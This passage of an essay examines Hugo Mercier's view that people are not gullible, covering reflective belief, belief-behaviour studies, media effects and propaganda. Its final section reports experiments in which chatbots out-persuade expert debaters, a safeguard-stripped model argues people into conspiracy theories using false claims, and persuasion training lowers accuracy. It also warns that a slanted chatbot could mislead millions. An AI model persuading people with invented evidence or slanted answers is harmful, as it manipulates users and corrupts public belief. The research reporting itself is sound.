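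Levy also allows that people can sincerely believe something without knowing how to apply it. Many people accept evolution but know little about it beyond the common ancestry of all life, so they still reason in ways that conflict with it. This explains inaction without assuming a second kind of belief, but it works better for evolution than for Pizzagate, where it is obvious what a believer should do.

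If Levy is right, fewer people believed Pizzagate than the polls suggested. That would support Mercier's general claim that people are not gullible, but it would weaken his explanation, because there would be fewer people who sincerely believed the theory without acting on it, and they are the people the idea of reflective belief is meant to explain.

### How well beliefs predict behaviour

Mercier makes his fullest case that false beliefs do little harm in *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022), a book chapter he wrote with Sacha Altay. They discuss false beliefs that spread widely from person to person, such as rumours and conspiracy theories, and argue that people hold most of these reflectively and that the beliefs rarely cause costly behaviour directly. Part of their evidence is that such beliefs usually lack the consequences they would have if people held them intuitively.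 As with Pizzagate, this reasoning risks being circular, because it uses the lack of consequences to show that the beliefs are reflective, and then uses their being reflective to explain the lack of consequences. Mercier and Altay also argue that different cultures justify similar behaviour with different false beliefs, which suggests that the behaviour comes first.

Mercier says that in every society a few per cent of people staunchly oppose vaccines and a larger group hesitates, and that this has been true since compulsory vaccination began in Britain. The stories about what vaccines do vary much more. People once feared that smallpox inoculation would turn them into cows, and others have since blamed vaccines for autism, sterility or AIDS. Mercier thinks the underlying cause of the opposition is that injecting a healthy baby with something derived from a disease feels wrong.

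Mercier interprets violence in the same way. Before the pogrom in Kishinev, in present-day Moldova, about a century ago, Christians spread the story that Jews had murdered a child. They then raped Jewish women, looted the wine stores and stole whatever they could. Upworthy Science quotes him as saying that they "made up something to justify it".

These comparisons are good evidence that no particular story is necessary, but they don't prove that stories have no effect. A parent who is uneasy about vaccines may still vaccinate until a frightening rumour persuades them not to. If looters need an excuse before they attack their neighbours, a rumour that supplies one helps to cause the attack, even if greed is the stronger motive.

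Measurements of behaviour give Mercier more support. In *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) report average correlations between beliefs and behaviour from a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses: 0.11 for health behaviour, 0.07 for environmental behaviour and 0.17 for behaviour of all kinds. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If half of a population holds a belief and half engages in some behaviour, a correlation of 0.11 means that 55.5% of believers and 44.5% of non-believers engage in it.

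Correlations between belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy and risky health behaviour ranged from −0.04 to 0.20 in measurements from a single point in time, and from almost zero to 0.12 in measurements over time. The measurements over time are more informative about causes but don't settle them, because someone who dislikes masks may adopt a theory that excuses not wearing one.

These figures suggest that conspiracy beliefs have little influence on behaviour, but also that this is not unusual, since health beliefs in general predict behaviour about as poorly. Mercier could reply that most beliefs about health and the environment are reflective too. That may be true, but he would again need a way to identify reflective beliefs that doesn't depend on their weak effects on behaviour.

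Granados Samayoa and Albarracín explain the weak link between belief and action without dividing beliefs into two kinds. They propose that a belief affects behaviour only if the person reasons from one to the other, and that people are more likely to do this when they want to act and when the chain of reasoning is short. The belief that vaccinating will protect one's family is one step from a decision, whereas someone who believes an election was fraudulent still has to work out who did it, what would help and whether to take part. Many of those who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 believed that a "deep state" had conspired against Donald Trump, but many more Americans with similar views stayed at home. On this account, Welch may have differed from the reviewer mainly in concluding that he personally could free the children.

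Studies that report more alarming links often measure what people say they would do. Bago, Rand and Pennycook's *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* cites research that associates conspiracy beliefs with weaker intentions to get vaccinated or keep a safe distance during the pandemic, and with stronger intentions to commit violent crimes. But people can easily state an intention without acting on it, and the same attitude may explain both the stated belief and the stated intention.

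Experiments can separate cause from effect, but they also often measure only intentions. Jolley and Douglas (2014) found that people who had read anti-vaccine conspiracy material were less willing to vaccinate an imaginary child. This suggests that such material can change minds at least briefly, which counts against the view that conspiracy theories only justify decisions people have already made. The study did not measure whether parents vaccinate their actual children.

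Insincere survey answers can exaggerate the link between belief and action as well as hide it. Someone who falsely claims both to believe a wild theory and to act on it makes the two look connected. Early in the pandemic, a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that 4% of Americans were drinking bleach to treat or prevent COVID-19. Levy describes how Litman and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey with checks for joke answers, such as asking people whether they had ever died of a heart attack. After they removed insincere and accidental answers, nobody was left who had deliberately swallowed a cleaning product.

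Observed violence is more reliable evidence, but surveys are poorly suited to studying it because one gunman among millions of believers would barely affect a correlation, however much harm he did. So the evidence supports Mercier's claim about the typical believer but leaves the danger from rare exceptions largely unmeasured.

### Who pays for a false belief?

Wiblin suggested to Mercier that there was "a little bit of a bait-and-switch" because he claims in the book that people are not gullible, but then sets aside the silly things they say they believe on the grounds that they don't act on them. Mercier replied, "That's true," and then gave his usual answer, that people sensibly check claims less when little is at stake for them.

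This is a substantial concession. People who accept false claims without much checking, because the claims don't affect them, are gullible about those claims in the ordinary sense. The remaining claim is that people are careful when their own interests are at stake. But people can't always tell in advance which beliefs will matter, as the fraud victims found. A woman with no children may casually accept a rumour about vaccines, then years later have to decide whether to vaccinate her child.

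The article in The Conversation objects that professed beliefs can do harm even if people never act on them. Repeating a racist conspiracy theory amounts to hate speech in itself, and constant talk of conspiracies lowers trust in experts. The article describes a hypothetical society in which most people denounce medicine to show their loyalty but see a doctor when they fall ill. A minority takes the talk seriously, grows more confident because everyone seems to agree, and refuses treatment, which puts others at risk during an epidemic. The insincere majority would be partly responsible for the minority's actions.

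Mercier acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that reflective beliefs can have "really dramatic social consequences" even though they do the individual no harm. He agreed with Wiblin that mistaken beliefs about nuclear power are an example. Someone who wrongly thinks that nuclear power is too dangerous loses almost nothing by it, and would gain almost nothing by spending evenings studying reactor design. But Mercier thinks one can plausibly argue that public opinion helped push Germany and Belgium to dismantle their reactors. He says studies have found that thousands of people died because coal plants replaced nuclear ones.

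Mercier suspects that people fear nuclear power because radiation triggers the disgust that evolved to protect them from germs, not because someone persuaded them to fear it. Radiation, like germs, is invisible, and people assume that even the smallest amount is harmful and that victims can pass it on. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it was sometimes hard to find people willing to treat the survivors. If he is right, the fear of nuclear power is not evidence that people are gullible. It does undercut any reassurance that false beliefs are harmless because they do little harm to the people who hold them, since in this case the mistake harmed others.

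Mercier says that holding such a belief is "bordering on being a bit immoral" rather than irrational, at least for people who vote on the issue without informing themselves. He is more forgiving of a vague dislike of nuclear power, because nobody can become an expert on everything. He also notes that dictators are shielded from the effects of their own mistakes much as voters are, with far worse results. Mao did not starve in the famine that his misguided policies caused, which killed tens of millions of people.

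## Do propaganda and misinformation change many people's minds?

Mistaken beliefs such as the fear of nuclear power can do widespread harm. Mercier thinks they spread mainly because they fit intuitions that people already have. In his view, writers, broadcasters and salesmen respond to this demand by telling the public what it wants to hear.

### Bloodletting without Galen

Bloodletting is usually blamed on Greek and Roman physicians, especially Galen, whose authority supposedly sustained the practice in the West for some 1,900 years. George Washington died in 1799 after the best doctors in America treated his throat infection by taking about two and a half litres of his blood, roughly half of what an adult has.

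Mercier told 80,000 Hours that about a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of Galen. Others use emetics, laxatives or sweating. All of these treatments rest on the idea that something bad inside the patient has to come out. He concludes that the practice came first, and that physicians in places like Rome added elaborate theories because they had to compete for patients who wanted an explanation.

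This comparison shows that people can arrive at bloodletting without an authority to teach them, but it doesn't show that authorities had no effect. If only a third of cultures bleed the sick, the intuition alone doesn't determine which treatment people choose, and prestigious doctors may help explain why Europeans kept choosing this one.

Mercier thinks another such intuition, unease about injecting healthy babies, lies behind vaccine hesitancy. He puts the hesitant at 10% to 20% or more of any society and thinks France is probably the worst case. But such attitudes can change quickly. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, he says that 80% of the French were hesitant when the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived, and that 80% supported them once people could see that they worked. He uses this example to show that people respond to good evidence. It also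 shows that people can set aside an intuition because of what they see and hear, so the supply of information matters too.

### A few per cent of the news

Mercier estimated in 2024 that false news makes up at most 2% or 3% of the information on social networks. He told Freethink that committed partisans consume 80% to 90% of online misinformation. He thinks it hardly influences them because they have already made up their minds. That doesn't quite follow, since they can still become angrier or more willing to act.

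In *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues reply to several researchers, including Mercier, who play down the problem. They accept that obviously fabricated news is a small part of what the average Westerner reads, but point out that the usual counts include little other misinformation. A well-known 2019 study by Grinberg and colleagues, for instance, looked only at websites known for publishing fabricated stories. Such counts miss a politician's misleading claim in a respectable newspaper, as well as true facts selected to deceive. Several sources can also promote the same false narrative, which then reaches people who never saw the original stories. And average exposure can be low while some people see far more falsehoods than others, such as a hesitant parent looking for information about vaccines.

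Mercier concedes part of this. He agreed completely when Wiblin said that false claims from governments, academics and major newspapers do more damage than any Russian botnet, because they reach more people and carry more authority. Mercier's 3% estimate doesn't cover such claims. Tay and colleagues give good reasons to distrust that low estimate, but they offer no figure of their own, so they don't show that the true amount is large.

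They also reject the argument that misinformation is only a symptom of deeper problems, such as distrust of institutions. If it were, they write, removing all of it would change nothing else. They compare it to a lit match, which needs oxygen to start a fire but is still a cause of the fire. Distrust may make people receptive to a false claim about vaccines, which may then deepen their distrust. They doubt that many people would have come to believe that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism without the media's heavy coverage of fraudulent research. They cite experiments and observational studies in which misinformation changed beliefs and behaviour. These studies are enough to refute the view that misinformation has no effects, but Mercier claims that the effects are small.

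### Fox News and Nazi radio

Broadcasting allows a better test of the size of media effects, because who receives a channel often depends on accidents that have little to do with politics. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared how voting changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 American towns, as the conservative channel Fox News gradually reached cable television in some of them. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points of the vote in the towns with the channel. Taking into account that many residents never watched it, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

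A shift of half a percentage point fits Mercier's view that mass persuasion rarely changes many people's minds. But it could still decide an election as close as the 2000 US presidential race, which came down to 537 votes in Florida.

Tay and colleagues cite a similar study of behaviour, in which Simonov and colleagues (2022) showed that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The study used differences in channels' positions in the cable line-up, which vary more or less randomly from place to place and affect how much people watch each channel. If viewers had simply sought out what they already believed, a channel's position should not have affected their behaviour.

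*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared German districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. Before 1933, when the government used radio against the Nazis, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in districts with better access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor and took control of the broadcasts, the effect reversed. Later, anti-Semitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but fewer in places where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

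Mercier would expect propaganda to work where it suits existing prejudice and to backfire elsewhere. But he cannot take much comfort from the finding, because propaganda can do more than change minds. The broadcasts led people who were already prejudiced to act on their prejudice in terrible ways.

Mercier takes a similar view of Russia. He thinks the state has stopped foreign media from changing Russians' minds about the invasion of Ukraine more than it has brainwashed them, so they have kept their earlier low opinion of Ukraine and their assumption that the government had good reasons. This partly answers Max Beilby, who asked where Russians got the idea that the West was the aggressor. But people who have watched state television for years may have got from it some of the beliefs they now use to check its claims, and plausibility checking doesn't protect them against propaganda that agrees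 with older propaganda.

### Many voices, one source

Critics who raise evolutionary mismatch also have state television and social media in mind. Mercier answers that the mismatch mainly makes people too closed to persuasion. In a small community, people know who is competent and who wishes them well, but they often can't tell this about strangers in the media. He told Freethink that they therefore become cautious and sceptical, and fail to change their minds even when they should.

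Mercier admits that people can be too trusting when they fail to notice that many people are repeating one source. His main example is tradition. A child hears the same taboo from parents, uncles and neighbours, who all learned it from the previous generation. Because so many trustworthy people seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, doubting them seems foolish.

This mistake can be very large. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a listener starts with no opinion. One source saying "yes" makes "yes" a little over twice as likely as "no". Ten independent sources saying "yes" make it nearly 5,000 times as likely. But if nine of them are repeating the first, the listener should be no more confident than after hearing one.

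Most real cases fall in between, because people don't pass on everything they hear. Mercier says that if ten sensible friends trust the same person, their trust is some evidence that the person is right. Levy, in *Response to Commentators*, likewise thinks that shared sources are less of a problem than many people believe, because each person checks a claim before repeating it. But friends tend to check claims against similar beliefs, especially in politics, so they are likely to miss the same errors.

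### Polluted environments

Levy based a theory on this dependence on other people in his book *Bad Beliefs* (2021). He argues that most people who reject the expert consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines are reasoning well from misleading evidence. Hardly anyone can assess climate science for themselves, so people have to rely on others. A conservative whose friends, news sources and politicians all dismiss climate change has good reason, as far as she can tell, to think that they have listened to genuine experts. She is wrong because she lives in what Levy calls a polluted epistemic environment, where the usual signs of reliability point to unreliable people.

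Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, restates this view and denies that it implies people are uncritical. He thinks people constantly check whether what they hear is plausible and consider the speaker's competence and motives, and he draws on the same work on epistemic vigilance as Mercier. He also accepts that, on this view, someone in a racist society could rationally believe its racist ideology.

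Levy's theory supports Mercier's claim about human nature but makes misinformation look more dangerous. If vigilant people can be badly wrong because of their surroundings, it matters who shapes those surroundings. In *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2023) criticizes Levy for neglecting this question. Some people profit from polluting these surroundings, both by spreading false claims and by manipulating the signs others use to judge competence and goodwill. She gives the example of Brazil's 2022 election, when the Supreme Court tried to stop President Bolsonaro and his supporters from spreading disinformation about the voting machines, and a bitter political fight followed.

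Levy agreed that polluters would resist any clean-up and said he was deeply pessimistic about stopping them. He added that clever deceivers target people's motivation by first convincing them that the subject doesn't matter much. This is a problem for Mercier, who defends people's carelessness about reflective beliefs by arguing that they check less when little is at stake. If deceivers can make the stakes seem low, they can weaken vigilance before they lie.

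### Chatbots as persuaders

When Wiblin asked in 2024 whether AI would make public debate worse, Mercier said he didn't think we should worry, though he admitted he didn't know much about language models. He argued that attention is the main limit on persuasion. The internet already holds far more articles than anyone will read, so a thousand more would make no difference. He did expect a good arguer who could answer each reader's objections to be much more persuasive than a book, but he couldn't see how to do this for large numbers of people who have little time.

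Chatbots can answer each person's objections, and they do it very well in experiments. In a 2025 *Science* study by Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues, nearly 77,000 British participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political topics, according to The Decoder. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views* reports that training models to persuade made them up to 51% more convincing, and certain instructions made them 27% more convincing. Giving a model personal information about the user mattered less. The most persuasive chatbots overwhelmed people with information, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

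In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven chatbot models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved participants 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a neutral chat. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points, and AI about 13. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as little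 and as slowly as a debater, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. AI also affected behaviour as well as stated opinions, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Open vigilance predicts some of this. Mercier has always said that good arguments change minds, and people seem to be responding to arguments here rather than to psychological tricks. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this reading with experiments in which chatbots argued people out of conspiracy theories. The conversations still worked when the researchers revealed that the AI was trying to persuade, presented the exchange as a debate or halved the length of its replies. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI not to use factual evidence and arguments.

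However, evidence can persuade people even when it is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. An ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. When the first model argued for a theory, more than a quarter of its checkable claims were false, yet participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them.

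Mercier could reply that these people had no firm opinion to check the claims against, and little at stake. The truth also had some advantages. Arguments against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of participants, compared with 7% for arguments in favour, and a second conversation that corrected the falsehoods brought belief below its starting level. But participants weighed the arguments, as Mercier says vigilant people do, and this didn't protect them because they couldn't tell invented evidence from real evidence. They were better protected when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its power to lower belief hardly changed.

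Another result is also awkward for Mercier. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some people thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and they were more likely to change their own. The quality of the arguments doesn't explain this difference. Vigilant listeners should care whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether the speaker is open to persuasion tells them little about either.

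Researchers know less about how long these changes last. Wardle (2026) notes that work on using AI to counter false beliefs has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that some of the effect of discussing theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk persisted. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims straight after the conversations, as ethics required, so their study can't show how long a false belief would have lasted. Committed believers are probably harder to persuade. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot that only questioned people about their reasons weakened belief in conspiracy theories on average, but had no effect on those most inclined to see conspiracies.

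Mercier's point about attention still applies, because people in experiments are paid to have the conversation. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up.

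A campaign that has to find willing listeners may therefore gain less from chatbots than the experiments suggest. But the companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of these chatbots gave slanted answers, friends who had each consulted it might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.
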